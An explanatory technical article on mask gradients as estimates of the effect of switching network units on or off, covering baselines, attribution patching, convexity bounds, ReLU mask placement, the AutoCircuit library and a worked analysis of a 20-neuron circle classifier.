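# Gradients of soft node-presence masks: estimating what happens when a unit is switched on or off

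## What is a soft node-presence mask, and what does its gradient measure?

A soft node-presence mask is a number that scales the output of one node, or unit, in a neural network. At 1 the unit works normally, at 0 a fixed substitute replaces its output, and values in between give a mixture of the two. Because the number varies continuously, one can differentiate the network's error with respect to it. The resulting slope, called the mask gradient, takes little computation and estimates how the error would change if the unit were switched on or off. Engineers use these estimates to decide which units to cut from a network that is too large, and researchers use them to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. Mozer and Smolensky used such a coefficient in *Skeletonization* in 1988 and called it the unit's attentional strength.

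A unit is any part of the network that can be switched on or off as a whole. It may be a single neuron or, in an image network, a channel (one of the parallel feature maps). In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. It may also be a feature, a direction in the network's internal numbers that a second model has learned to identify. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

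The direct way to find out what a unit contributes is to ablate it, which means switching it off, running the network again and comparing the losses. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this one head at a time for BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. That takes 144 runs over the test data in addition to the ordinary one. Finer units require far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count a neuron at each position of the text as a separate node, which gives 2.7 billion nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Each node would need a separate run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, still give this linear growth in the number of runs as the reason why practitioners screen with gradients and intervene directly only on a short list.

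### The masked output and its baseline

Write a for the unit's output, in general a list of numbers, and b for its baseline, which is what the unit outputs when it is off. The rest of the network then receives the masked output

h = m·a + (1 − m)·b

where m is the presence mask. At m = 1 this is a, at m = 0 it is b, and at m = 0.5 it is the midpoint of the two. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, use the same blend for connections between units, again with 1 for a preserved connection and 0 for an ablated one. Three baselines are common:

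- Zero: the unit outputs zeros, and the masked output is simply m·a.
- The average: the unit outputs its mean over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this mean over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
- The value on another input: the unit outputs what it computed on a second prompt, usually one that differs from the first in a single detail such as a name. Running the network with this replacement is activation patching.

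*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component. "Switching a unit off" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has chosen b, even if zero seems like the natural choice.

### The gradient, and why one backward pass is enough

Rewriting the masked output as h = b + m·(a − b) makes the derivation short. Raising m by a small amount ε moves h by ε·(a − b). The loss L then changes by that movement multiplied by the derivative of L with respect to h, and dividing by ε gives

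∂L/∂m = (a − b) · ∂L/∂h

The dot means multiplying component by component and adding the products. If one mask covers the unit at every position of a text, the sum also runs over positions. Averaging these sums over examples then gives the slope of the average loss.

Suppose a unit outputs (2, −1) and the derivative of the loss with respect to that output is (−0.4, 0.6). With a baseline of zero, the mask gradient is 2·(−0.4) + (−1)·0.6 = −1.4. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), it is 1.5·(−0.4) + (−1)·0.6 = −1.2. With a baseline of (3, −1), the output minus the baseline is (−1, 0) and the gradient is +0.4, so the sign has flipped even though only the baseline changed.

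For a baseline of zero and a mask at 1, the formula reduces to the unit's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Michel and colleagues used the chain rule to derive this expression for attention heads. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) also multiplies these two quantities element by element, and sums over the batch, the sequence and the dimensions of the head. Both works take absolute values, which the formula does not require. This keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling but discards the sign.

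When m is not 1, the gradient in the shortcut "output times gradient" must be taken with respect to h, the number that the network receives. The derivative with respect to a has an extra factor of m, so at m = 0 it is zero for every unit, while the mask gradient generally is not.

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, supplies ∂L/∂h. The computer runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results, then goes through the operations in reverse order, starting from the loss. At each operation, it uses the chain rule to turn the derivative with respect to the output into derivatives with respect to the inputs, then uses those to continue to the preceding operation. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has calculated ∂L/∂h for every unit in the network. Calculating each mask gradient then takes one more product of two short lists of numbers.

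According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all the derivatives of a single-valued function takes less than six times as long as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a multiple of about four to five. Neither multiple grows with the number of units. Computing the derivatives also takes more memory, because the backward pass needs the stored results of the forward pass. When the baseline comes from a second prompt, collecting the baselines takes one more forward pass, so Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes on a pair of prompts.

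One backward pass computes the gradients at the current setting of all the masks. If half of the units are on and half are off, it gives the gradient at 1 for each unit that is on and the gradient at 0 for each unit that is off, with all the other units left as they are. Getting the gradient at 0 for every unit with all the others on requires a separate forward pass for each unit with only that unit switched off, which is the same forward pass used to ablate it.

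### Signs, and the exact effect of the switch

Let g(m) be the mask gradient at mask value m. The switching effect of a unit is the loss with the unit on minus the loss with it off, all other masks held fixed. Holding the masks fixed does not freeze the other units' outputs, since later units still respond to whatever changes in their inputs. Extending the slope at one end in a straight line to the other end gives two estimates:

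- turning the unit off changes the loss by about −g(1);
- turning the unit on changes the loss by about +g(0).

Both g(1) and g(0) therefore estimate the same switching effect, and a negative value indicates a unit that helps. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) follows this convention and labels heads with a negative gradient at 1 as supportive. Mozer and Smolensky use the opposite sign. They define relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, so a useful unit has positive relevance.

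Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, also has the opposite sign. Kramár and colleagues write its estimate as the unit's value on the second prompt minus its value on the first, multiplied by the gradient on the first. In the notation used here, this is (b − a)·∂L/∂h at m = 1, or −g(1). The importance score from the pruning literature and the attribution score from interpretability research are therefore the same slope with different baselines and signs, though the attribution score often uses a measure such as the difference between two output scores instead of the loss.

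No approximation is necessary if one knows the gradient all the way along. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

L(on) − L(off) = ∫₀¹ g(m) dm

so the switching effect is the average of the mask gradient between 0 and 1. The identity survives the corners that piecewise linear networks put into the loss. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), applies the same idea to a network's inputs by accumulating gradients along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. The attributions add up to the difference in output between the two ends, and if the ends differ in only one variable, that variable receives the whole difference. Moving a single mask from 0 to 1 is exactly this case.

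A constructed example shows how far the slopes at m = 0 and m = 1 can be from the average slope. Take a two-class classifier and let z be its logit for the correct class, the raw score before conversion to a probability. With the unit off, z is −1 and the correct class has a probability of 27%. With the unit on, z is 2 and the probability is 88%. For mask values between 0 and 1, z = −1 + 3m. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to the mask is g(m) = −3/(1 + e^z).

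| Mask m | Logit z | Loss | Mask gradient g(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.313 | −2.19 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.826 | −1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.474 | −1.13 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.252 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.127 | −0.36 |

The switching effect is 0.127 − 1.313 = −1.19. A linear estimate from the gradient at m = 1 gives a rise in loss of 0.36 when the unit is switched off, less than a third of the true rise. The same estimate from the gradient at m = 0 gives a fall of 2.19 when the unit is switched on, nearly twice the true fall. Both gradients are correct slopes, but they differ because the loss flattens as the classifier becomes confident. The rate at which g changes with m is called curvature. If there were no curvature, g(0), g(1) and the switching effect would be equal.

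Evaluating the gradient at a few more mask values brings the estimate close to the true value. The gradient at the midpoint is −1.13, and the plain average of the five gradients in the table is −1.21. But each additional mask value requires another forward and backward pass. The integral is also exact for one unit only if the other masks stay fixed.

### Masking before or after a ReLU

The mask's position matters when computing the gradient at m = 0. A ReLU, a very common activation function, passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let p be the input to a neuron's ReLU, and let the baseline be zero. The mask can go after the ReLU, giving m·ReLU(p), or before it, giving ReLU(m·p). The two expressions are equal for every m of 0 or more, so the choice between them doesn't change the network's output.

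The computed gradient at m = 0 depends on whether the mask comes before or after the ReLU. With the mask after it, the gradient is ReLU(p)·∂L/∂h, which is correct. With the mask before it, the chain rule gives ReLU′(m·p)·p·∂L/∂h, and at m = 0 the ReLU's input is exactly 0. The ReLU has no ordinary derivative there, because its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the software needs a convention. JAX, a library for numerical computing, defines the derivative as 0. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, also uses 0, because its general rule, according to *Autograd mechanics*, is to take the smallest admissible slope at a corner of a convex function. Every neuron with its mask before the ReLU therefore has a computed gradient of exactly zero at m = 0, however useful the neuron would be if switched on.

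For a neuron with p = 2 and ∂L/∂h = −0.5, moving the mask from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.01 whether the mask is applied before or after the ReLU, so the slope for an upward step is −1. At a mask value of 0, automatic differentiation returns −1 if the mask comes after the ReLU, but 0 if it comes before.

*Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) studied how this arbitrary value affects ordinary training. In theory, any choice between 0 and 1 has a negligible influence there, but at 32-bit precision the paper found considerable variations in the output of backpropagation about half of the time. The problem is worse with a mask of 0 in front of the ReLU, because the mask sets the input of every switched-off neuron to exactly 0. Choosing 1 as the slope would not fix this either, because the software would then return p·∂L/∂h even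 for neurons with a negative p, which output 0 at any mask value from 0 to 1.

With a ReLU, both placements give the same gradient at m = 1, so checking it there won't reveal that the mask was placed before the activation function. The fault shows up at m = 0, where every gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying after the activation function fixes this, as does evaluating the gradient at a small positive mask value. With a smooth activation function, only a mask placed after it gives the blend m·a. For example, the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has a slope of one half at zero. For p = 2, the output therefore starts to rise from m = 0 at a rate of 1 if the mask is placed before the GELU, compared with 1.95 if it is placed after. Both placements give the same outputs at m = 0 and m = 1, and therefore the same switching effect, but their gradients at those points differ.

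### Choosing the mask value in AutoCircuit

AutoCircuit is a software library for finding circuits, the subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour in a language model. Its masks sit on edges, the connections from one unit's output to a later unit's input. *How To Do Patching Fast*, the post that introduced the library, explains that patching all the edges that leave a unit amounts to patching the unit. By the chain rule, a unit's mask gradient is the sum of the mask gradients of its outgoing edges, provided that they share a baseline and a mask value. According to AutoCircuit's *Patch wrapper* page, the mask is an ordinary PyTorch parameter that interpolates between the default and the ablated activations, so the usual backward pass computes its gradient.

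AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* page documents a function that does this, `mask_gradient_prune_scores`. The user supplies either `mask_val` or `integrated_grad_samples`. With `mask_val`, the function sets every mask in the model to that value and computes the gradient there. With `integrated_grad_samples`, it moves all the masks from 0 to 1 in steps and averages the gradients over the steps. The user chooses the baseline separately. By default, the ablated activations come from a corrupted version of the input, but zeros and several kinds of mean are also available.

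AutoCircuit uses the reverse scale, where a mask of 0.0 means the original value and 1.0 means the ablated one, so the library's mask is 1 − m. Setting `mask_val=0` therefore gives the slope with everything present, which is the gradient at 1 in the notation above. When the function differentiates the raw logits, this setting reproduces edge attribution patching, the version of attribution patching for connections. In a test reported on AutoCircuit's *edge attribution patching* page, the two outputs are exactly the same. Setting `mask_val=1` gives the gradient at 0, with every other edge off too.

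The averaged version does not give the switching effect of each edge, because all the masks move together. For example, if the loss is −m₁·m₂, two parts reduce the loss only when both are present. Moving both masks together from 0 to 1 gives each part an average gradient of −0.5, and the two add up to the total change of −1. But switching on the first part changes the loss by −1 when the second is on and by 0 when the second is off.

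The reversed scale also changes the sign of the scores. The user chooses one of three losses: minus the average score of the correct answers, minus the average difference between the scores of correct and wrong answers, or a mean squared error. The library differentiates the chosen loss with respect to 1 − m, so a helpful edge gets a positive score. The sign doesn't affect the library's rankings, which use absolute values, but anyone who wants ∂L/∂m from a stored score has to reverse its sign.

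## What does the sign of the gradient say about a unit?

The sign of a mask gradient gives the direction in which the loss moves when the mask moves a little. With two signs and two ends of the mask, there are four readings:

| | Negative gradient | Positive gradient |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 (unit on) | Turning the unit down slightly raises the loss | Turning the unit down slightly lowers the loss |
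| At 0 (unit off) | Letting in a little of the unit lowers the loss | Letting in a little of the unit raises the loss |

All four concern a small step, say from 100% to 99% of the unit's strength. Removing the unit is a step from 100% to 0%, and the loss can fall at first but still end up higher than it started. A positive gradient at 1 therefore means that weakening the unit slightly would lower the loss, but removing it entirely could still raise it.

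### Four examples

Suppose a two-class classifier is tested on four examples. On three of them, the unit raises the correct class's logit from −1 to 2, as in the earlier constructed example. On the fourth, it lowers the correct class's logit from 2 to −1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−2 + 3m)).

| | Gradient at 0 | Gradient at 1 | Switching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three | −2.19 | −0.36 | −1.19 |
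| The fourth | +0.36 | +2.19 | +1.19 |
| Average of all four | −1.56 | +0.28 | −0.59 |

Removing the unit raises the average loss by 0.59, from 0.42 to 1.02, whereas extrapolating from the gradient at a mask of 1 gives a decrease of 0.28. The gradient is still a correct slope. The average loss is lowest, at 0.39, when the mask is about 0.80, so the unit is somewhat too strong. But lowering the mask to that point reduces the loss by only 0.03, about a twentieth of the increase caused by removing the unit.

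One example outweighs three because the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers. Its derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is the probability the network gives that class. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this property to explain why training stops pushing down a wrong answer that is already improbable. With the unit on, the wrong class has a probability of 12% on each of the first three examples and 73% on the fourth. The unit moves the logit by 3 in every case, so the gradient is 0.36 in the helpful direction on each of the first three examples and 2.19 in the harmful direction on the fourth. The average gradient at 1 therefore mostly reflects the examples that the network currently gets wrong. The examples it gets right, partly because of this unit, contribute little to the average until the unit is switched off.

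With two classes and a logit that changes linearly with the mask, the gradient on a single example never changes sign, so a sign change can only come from averaging over examples. With three classes, the sign can change on a single example. Suppose the logits with the unit off are 0 for the correct class, 2 for wrong class A and −1 for wrong class B, and the unit adds 2, 0 and 4 to them. At first the unit helps by raising the correct class's logit toward A's, but by the time it is fully on, B has the largest logit. The gradient is −1.60 with the mask at 0 and +0.73 with the mask at 1, and switching the unit on changes the loss by −0.62.

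### Why the gradient only rises

In all these cases the gradient at 0 is the lower of the two. That follows from the convexity of cross-entropy, provided that the logits are linear in the mask. Let class k have the logit z_k = c_k + m·d_k, where c_k is its value with the unit off and d_k is the unit's push on that class. With y for the correct class, the loss is

L(m) = log Σ e^(z_k) − z_y

Differentiating once gives

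g(m) = Σ p_k·d_k − d_y

where p_k is the probability of class k at that mask value. The mask gradient is thus the unit's average push over all classes, weighted by their probabilities, minus its push on the correct class. Differentiating again gives

g′(m) = Σ p_k·d_k² − (Σ p_k·d_k)²

This is the variance of the pushes under the network's own probabilities. A variance is never negative, so g never decreases as m goes from 0 to 1. The same holds when g is averaged over examples, because an average of nondecreasing functions is also nondecreasing.

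The switching effect is the average of g between 0 and 1, and the average of a rising function lies between its two end values:

g(0) ≤ L(on) − L(off) ≤ g(1)

In the four examples this reads −1.56 ≤ −0.59 ≤ 0.28. Several things follow for a unit whose other masks stay fixed:

- If both gradients are negative, the unit helps. The gradient at 1 settles this alone, since the gradient at 0 is then negative as well. Removing the unit raises the loss by at least the size of the gradient at 1.
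- If both are positive, the unit harms. Here the gradient at 0 is enough, and switching the unit on raises the loss by at least that much.
- If the gradient is negative at 0 and positive at 1, the best strength lies in between, and the signs leave open whether fully on beats fully off.
- A positive gradient at 0 with a negative one at 1 cannot occur. Anyone who measures this pair in the same background knows that the assumption of linear logits has failed.

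A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the loss after removing or adding a unit is at least as high as the straight-line estimate from the gradient. This matters most for pruning, because the gradient at 1 gives a lower bound on the damage from removing a unit but no upper bound. No value of that gradient, however positive, guarantees that the removal is harmless.

Measuring the curvature at 1 as well as the gradient can reveal a misleading sign without a run in which the unit is off. Zhang and Wang split the error of the one-gradient estimate into half the curvature along the path and a smaller third-order remainder. Their reliability score is the half-curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. Computing the score takes one more backward pass for each component. In the four examples,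 the average curvature at 1 is 1.15, half of that is 0.58, and the score is about 2. Adding 0.58 to the predicted change of −0.28 gives a rise of 0.30 on removal, which has the right sign but is only about half the true rise of 0.59.

### Averaging the two ends

When the two gradients bracket the switching effect, the obvious estimate is their average, (g(0) + g(1))/2. This is the trapezoid rule, which replaces g with a straight line between its endpoints. In the four examples it gives −0.64, while the true value is −0.59. The estimate is exact if g is a straight line, and under convexity its error is at most half the distance between the two gradients.

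That distance can be large enough to give the estimated average the wrong sign. Suppose a unit raises the correct logit from 0 to 10 on one example and lowers it from 2 to −1 on another. The trapezoid rule estimates an average change in loss of −0.61, but the true average is +0.25, so the unit is harmful on average. On the first example, the slope starts steep and flattens quickly as the classifier becomes confident, but the rule treats it as if it faded evenly over the whole path.

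For one unit in one background, the trapezoid rule also saves no computation, because the run that supplies the gradient at 0 already gives the exact switching effect. The rule becomes useful when many units share the same runs. If one switches each unit on or off independently at random, every backward pass gives each unit's gradient at either 0 or 1. Over many runs, the average gradient at 0 and the average at 1 cover the same mix of backgrounds, so their mean estimates the average switching effect over that mix. Measurements on a network of 20 neurons use such random settings.

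Interpretability researchers use a variant that needs less computation. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) scored all the edges of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with two backward passes, averaging the gradients from the ordinary run and a run on a corrupted prompt. They judged the scores by faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the selected circuit takes its corrupted value. On six tasks this average clearly beat the gradient from the ordinary run alone. Their own method, which averages over five blended inputs, was better than the two-gradient average on only one task, subject–verb agreement. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) adopted the two-gradient average to find where in a model a given feature is active.

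In the corrupted run, however, every other unit is off too, so the second gradient is taken against a different background and the bracket does not apply. For the earlier loss −m₁·m₂, the two-gradient average is −0.5, half the effect of switching either unit while the other is on. The good results on circuits show that the average is useful for selecting edges, but they are not evidence that it estimates each switching effect accurately.

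A single gradient at the midpoint does about as well as the two ends together. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that it estimates the effect of replacing a whole internal state with an error of third order in the size of the change. In the four examples the midpoint gradient is −0.57, which differs from the true value by 0.03, in the opposite direction from the average of the two ends. When several points are used, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends placing each at the middle of its interval, because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of points. Hanna and colleagues include the fully-on end but not the fully-off end, and with this one-sided spacing the error shrinks only in proportion to the number of points. With five points on the path of the four examples, the one-sided average is −0.41 and the midpoint average is −0.59.

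### Where the guarantee ends

The logits are linear in a unit's mask if the unit is in the last hidden layer and feeds a purely linear output layer. This includes every hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer, however irregular the network's response to its input. Linearity is not guaranteed if more nonlinear layers follow the unit.

A single later ReLU can put the switching effect outside the range between the two endpoint gradients. For example, the unit may feed a neuron that becomes active only when the mask m passes one half, making the correct class's logit ReLU(4m − 2). The gradient is then 0 at m = 0 and −0.48 at m = 1, but the switching effect is −0.57. A later layer that saturates can make both endpoint gradients misleading. In trained language models, most of the curvature comes from later in the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full path from a unit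 to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated.

Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which divide a layer's numbers by their overall size. Even a neuron in the last layer passes through one before its output reaches the logits. If the state is (3m, 4) and the step scales it to length 1, the first number is 0.60 at m = 1 but 0.35 at m = 0.5, rather than the 0.30 a linear response would give. Units in earlier layers can also change the attention pattern, which is the set of weights a head uses to read from other positions. These weights must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest, and this also makes the logits change non-linearly with m.

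*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes relevance patching, a variant of attribution patching that treats the normalisation scale and the attention pattern as constants in the backward pass. This removes both sources of curvature from the gradient but not from the network. Switching the unit off still changes the scale and the pattern, so relevance patching does not restore the bracket.

The gradient's accuracy also depends on the choice of measure. If the logits are linear in the mask, so is the difference between two of them, and the gradient at either end gives its exact change. In a deep network, later layers can still make that difference nonlinear. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) measured the logit difference between right and wrong answers in a small transformer as they gradually moved one edge to its corrupted value.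 The difference improved slightly, but at a slowing rate, so the gradient at the start overestimated the improvement. A convex loss leads to the same overestimate, but here it occurred without one.

The same regularity does not hold for probabilities, because they follow an S-shaped curve. If the loss is minus the probability of the correct class and the logit again rises from −1 to 2, the gradients at the ends are −0.59 and −0.31, but the switching effect is −0.61, larger in magnitude than either.

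Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far the network's output distribution has moved from its original one. It is convex under the same conditions as cross-entropy, but it has its minimum of zero at the unaltered network. Syed and colleagues point out that every gradient there is zero, so the gradient at 1 has no sign. If removing a unit lowers the probability of the correct class from 88% to 27%, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.83, but the gradient at 1 is still zero. Since the divergence cannot be negative, it also counts any change to the output as damage, even when the removed unit was making the answers worse.

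A negative contributor is a candidate for removal when pruning a model, but it may be essential to explaining the model, so Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score. In their test, where the model must name the recipient of an object, several attention heads work against the right answer. Selecting only helpful edges would give a circuit that performs better but leaves out part of what the model does. Venhoff and colleagues keep the sign and group positive and negative edges separately, so that the edges in each group push the output in the same direction.

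## What do the gradients show in a network of 20 neurons?

In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output layer, the logits are linear in every mask, so the change in loss from switching a neuron on lies between its mask gradient when off and its mask gradient when on. In the series of posts *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, Hobson (2022) trained such a network and recorded the mask gradients of all its neurons in 3,000 versions with random neurons switched off.

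The network classifies points in the square from −1 to 1 as inside or outside a circle. It takes a point's two coordinates as input and has 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Hobson trained it on 1,000 random points for 20 passes with every mask at 1. The masks multiply the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, and the baseline is zero. Masking before the ReLU would give the same outputs but different computed gradients for neurons that are off, although Hobson remarked that it would be no different.

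He then drew 1,000 random masks at each of three presence probabilities, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, switching each neuron on independently with that probability. For each mask he computed the loss and the 20 mask gradients on one fixed set of test points. The table pools the 20,000 gradients at each probability, whether the neuron was on or off. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Presence probability | Mean loss | Mean log loss | Mean gradient of loss | Mean gradient of log loss |
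|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.028 | −0.080 (0.448) | −0.069 (0.368) | −0.075 (0.361) |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | −0.285 (0.554) | −0.048 (0.335) | −0.058 (0.384) |
| 0.75 | 0.584 | −0.729 (0.613) | −0.027 (0.267) | −0.047 (0.446) |

With all neurons on, the loss is 0.117. At a presence probability of 0.5, the thinned networks' average loss is above 0.693, the loss of a classifier that assigns 50% to every point. The remaining neurons still contribute at full strength, so the thinned networks can make confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily.

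"Log loss" here means the logarithm of the average cross-entropy, although some textbooks use the term for the cross-entropy itself. Hobson switched to it because the losses had a long tail of very bad networks, while their logarithms were close to normally distributed. The printed figures are consistent with this. If the logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean loss is e^(μ + σ²/2), which gives 1.020, 0.877 and 0.582 for the three probabilities, each within 1% of the measured mean. The gradient of the log loss is the gradient of the loss divided by the loss.

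### Neurons that are on and neurons that are off

The pooled means are slightly negative, as one would expect if neurons help on average. Hobson then split the gradients of the log loss at probability 0.5 by the state of the neuron, and the result was not what he had expected:

| State of the neuron | Mean gradient of log loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| On | +0.056 | 0.359 |
| Off | −0.173 | 0.373 |

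On average, then, turning a working neuron down slightly or a missing one up slightly would improve the network. The masks are random, so both groups of gradients come from the same mix of backgrounds, and the result can't be explained by the wrong neurons happening to be on. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two means is 0.228, and each mean would have a standard error of only about 0.012 even if all the gradients from one mask counted as a single observation.

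Convexity explains the gap because it makes a neuron's gradient at 1 at least as high as its gradient at 0 in every background. The mean gradient is positive for neurons that are on and negative for neurons that are off, which suggests that in a half-empty network the best strength for a neuron is often between 0 and 1.

This argument is exact for the loss, but the table shows the logarithm of the loss, and the logarithm of a convex function need not be convex. In the constructed example of a single test point, where a unit raises the logit from −1 to 2, the gradient of the loss rises from −2.19 to −0.36. Dividing by the loss gives the gradient of its logarithm, which falls from −1.67 to −2.82, so the order reverses. For the average of the four examples, the divided gradients are −1.53 at 0 and +0.66 at 1, so the order stays the same.

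The second derivative of log L shows what decides between the two cases:

(log L)″ = L″/L − (L′/L)²

The second derivative of the log-loss, (log L)″, equals the relative curvature L″/L minus the square of the log-loss gradient. In Hobson's data, that square averages about 0.15. The gap between the two means, 0.23, is the average of (log L)″ along the path, so L″/L must average roughly 0.38. The curvature of the loss was therefore large enough to outweigh the effect of the logarithm, which was not guaranteed.

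### Predicting the effect of ten more neurons

Going from a presence probability of 0.25 to 0.75 adds about 10 neurons on average. The mean log loss falls by 0.648 over that range. Multiplying each of the mean gradients at the midpoint, 0.5, by ten gives three predictions of the change:

| Gradient used | Predicted change in mean log loss |
|---|---|
| Neurons that are on | +0.56 |
| Neurons that are off | −1.73 |
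| All neurons pooled | −0.58 |
| Measured change | −0.65 |

The on-gradient has the wrong sign, and the off-gradient overstates the benefit by a factor of 2.7. The pooled mean is within 10% of the measured change. At a presence probability of 0.5, about half of the gradients come from neurons that are on and half from neurons that are off, so pooling them amounts to the trapezoid rule. Some of the remaining difference of 0.06 may be noise, since the standard error is about 0.024 for the measured change and about 0.027 for the pooled prediction if we treat the 20,000 gradients as independent.

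Before splitting the gradients, Hobson made the same comparison for the loss itself as a sanity check. The predicted change, ten times the pooled gradient at 0.5, is −0.475, and the measured change is −0.443. The prediction is 7% too large, whereas for the log loss it was 10% too small.

The pooled mean works this well only because the presence probability is 0.5. The table of pooled gradients suggests that each extra neuron helps less as the network fills up, with the mean gradient shrinking from −0.069 to −0.027. The measured losses show the opposite:

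| Average number of neurons on | Fall in mean loss | Fall per added neuron |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| From 10 to 15 | 0.294 | 0.059 |
| From 15 to 20 | 0.467 | 0.093 |

Because of convexity, gradients from neurons that are off overestimate the benefit of switching a neuron on, and gradients from neurons that are on underestimate it. Three quarters of the pooled gradients come from off neurons at a probability of 0.25, and three quarters come from on neurons at 0.75, so the trend in the pooled means largely reflects this changing mix. A repeat of the experiment at another probability can correct for this by averaging the on-gradients and off-gradients separately, then taking the mean of the two averages with equal weights. Hobson gives the split only for 0.5, so his figures don't allow this correction at 0.25 and 0.75.

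### Differences between neurons and between inputs

Whether a neuron is on or off accounts for only about 9% of the variance in the gradients of the log loss, as calculated from the means and standard deviations at 0.5. The rest comes from which neuron it is and which others are present.

Some neurons have little effect on the loss. In three of the 1,000 masks at probability 0.75, neuron 14 was the only one missing, and the loss was 0.119 instead of 0.117. When Hobson plotted each neuron's gradients separately, those of neuron 11 were much smaller than those of neuron 4. Such differences in scale may explain why the pooled distribution of loss gradients has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Mixing narrow and wide bell curves produces that shape because the narrow ones add many values near zero and the wide ones add extreme values.

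The distribution of log-loss gradients also dips at zero, at all three probabilities. Hobson separated on from off because he hypothesized that two single-peaked distributions overlap there, but he leaves the dip unexplained. If both groups are roughly bell-shaped, the split does not produce the dip. Two normal distributions of equal size and spread merge into a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and here they are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart.

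All these gradients are averages over the test points. Hobson also mapped the gradient for each neuron at each point of the plane, with every neuron on. The gradients are close to zero far from the circle's edge, because the network is confident there, and largest in a ring around the edge, where the network is uncertain.

Within that ring, the same neuron helps at some points and harms at others. Neurons 0, 9, 10 and 19 push every point towards "inside", regardless of the input. This improves the predictions within the circle and worsens them just outside it. Each of the other neurons labels everything on one side of a straight line as "outside". This helps with points outside the circle but harms the predictions for some points inside it that fall on the same side of the line. These effects partly cancel in a neuron's average gradient, so a small average can hide large effects on individual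 inputs.

### Flipping neurons one at a time

Hobson also tested how quickly a network's performance changes as its mask does. He started from a random mask at probability 0.5 and flipped each neuron to its opposite state, one at a time in random order. He recorded the log loss at the start and after each of the 20 flips, and repeated this for many paths.

After five or six flips, the correlation with the starting log loss was no longer significant, but by the end of the path it was positive again. If a thinned network did well, the network made of exactly the neurons it lacked usually did well too.

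This could not happen if each neuron made a fixed, separate contribution to the log loss. Reversing the mask would then turn every above-average contribution into a below-average one, and the correlation would be −1. To see what is needed instead, we can recode each mask as s = +1 for on and s = −1 for off. Any function of the 20 masks is then a sum of products of the s values, each with a fixed coefficient. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) uses this expansion for genes, with single-unit terms as the additive part and products of two or more as the interactions.

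Reversing the mask changes the sign of every product with an odd number of factors and leaves the even ones unchanged. The noise-stability formula in *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) gives the covariance for a random mask and its reverse as the sum of the squared coefficients of the even products, excluding the constant term, minus the sum for the odd products. A positive correlation therefore means that interactions among even numbers of neurons outweigh the separate contributions of single neurons and all the other odd terms combined.

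Hobson suspects the reason is that a thinned network does well if its remaining neurons are balanced, meaning spread evenly over the top, bottom, left and right of the circle. Since the full network is balanced, the missing neurons must then be balanced too. For example, suppose two neurons push in opposite directions with equal force and the loss is (m₁ − m₂)². The loss is 0 with both on or both off and 1 with only one on, so reversing the mask never changes it. In the recoded masks, the loss equals ½ − ½·s₁s₂, which has a pair term and no single-neuron terms.

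The speed of the decay supports the same conclusion. With 20 neurons and separate contributions only, the correlation after d flips is 1 − d/10, which is 0.5 after five flips and 0.4 after six. With pair terms only, it is ((20 − 2d)² − 20)/380, which is 0.21 after five flips and 0.12 after six, and it returns to 1 after twenty. The measured decay is closer to the pair terms, although a correlation below 1 after twenty flips would require some odd terms too. *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (2013) derives a simpler pattern, in which the correlation decays exponentially with the number of flips if the strength of the interactions, adjusted for how many there are of each order, decays exponentially with their order. That pattern cannot describe this network, because the correlation would barely recover by the twentieth flip.

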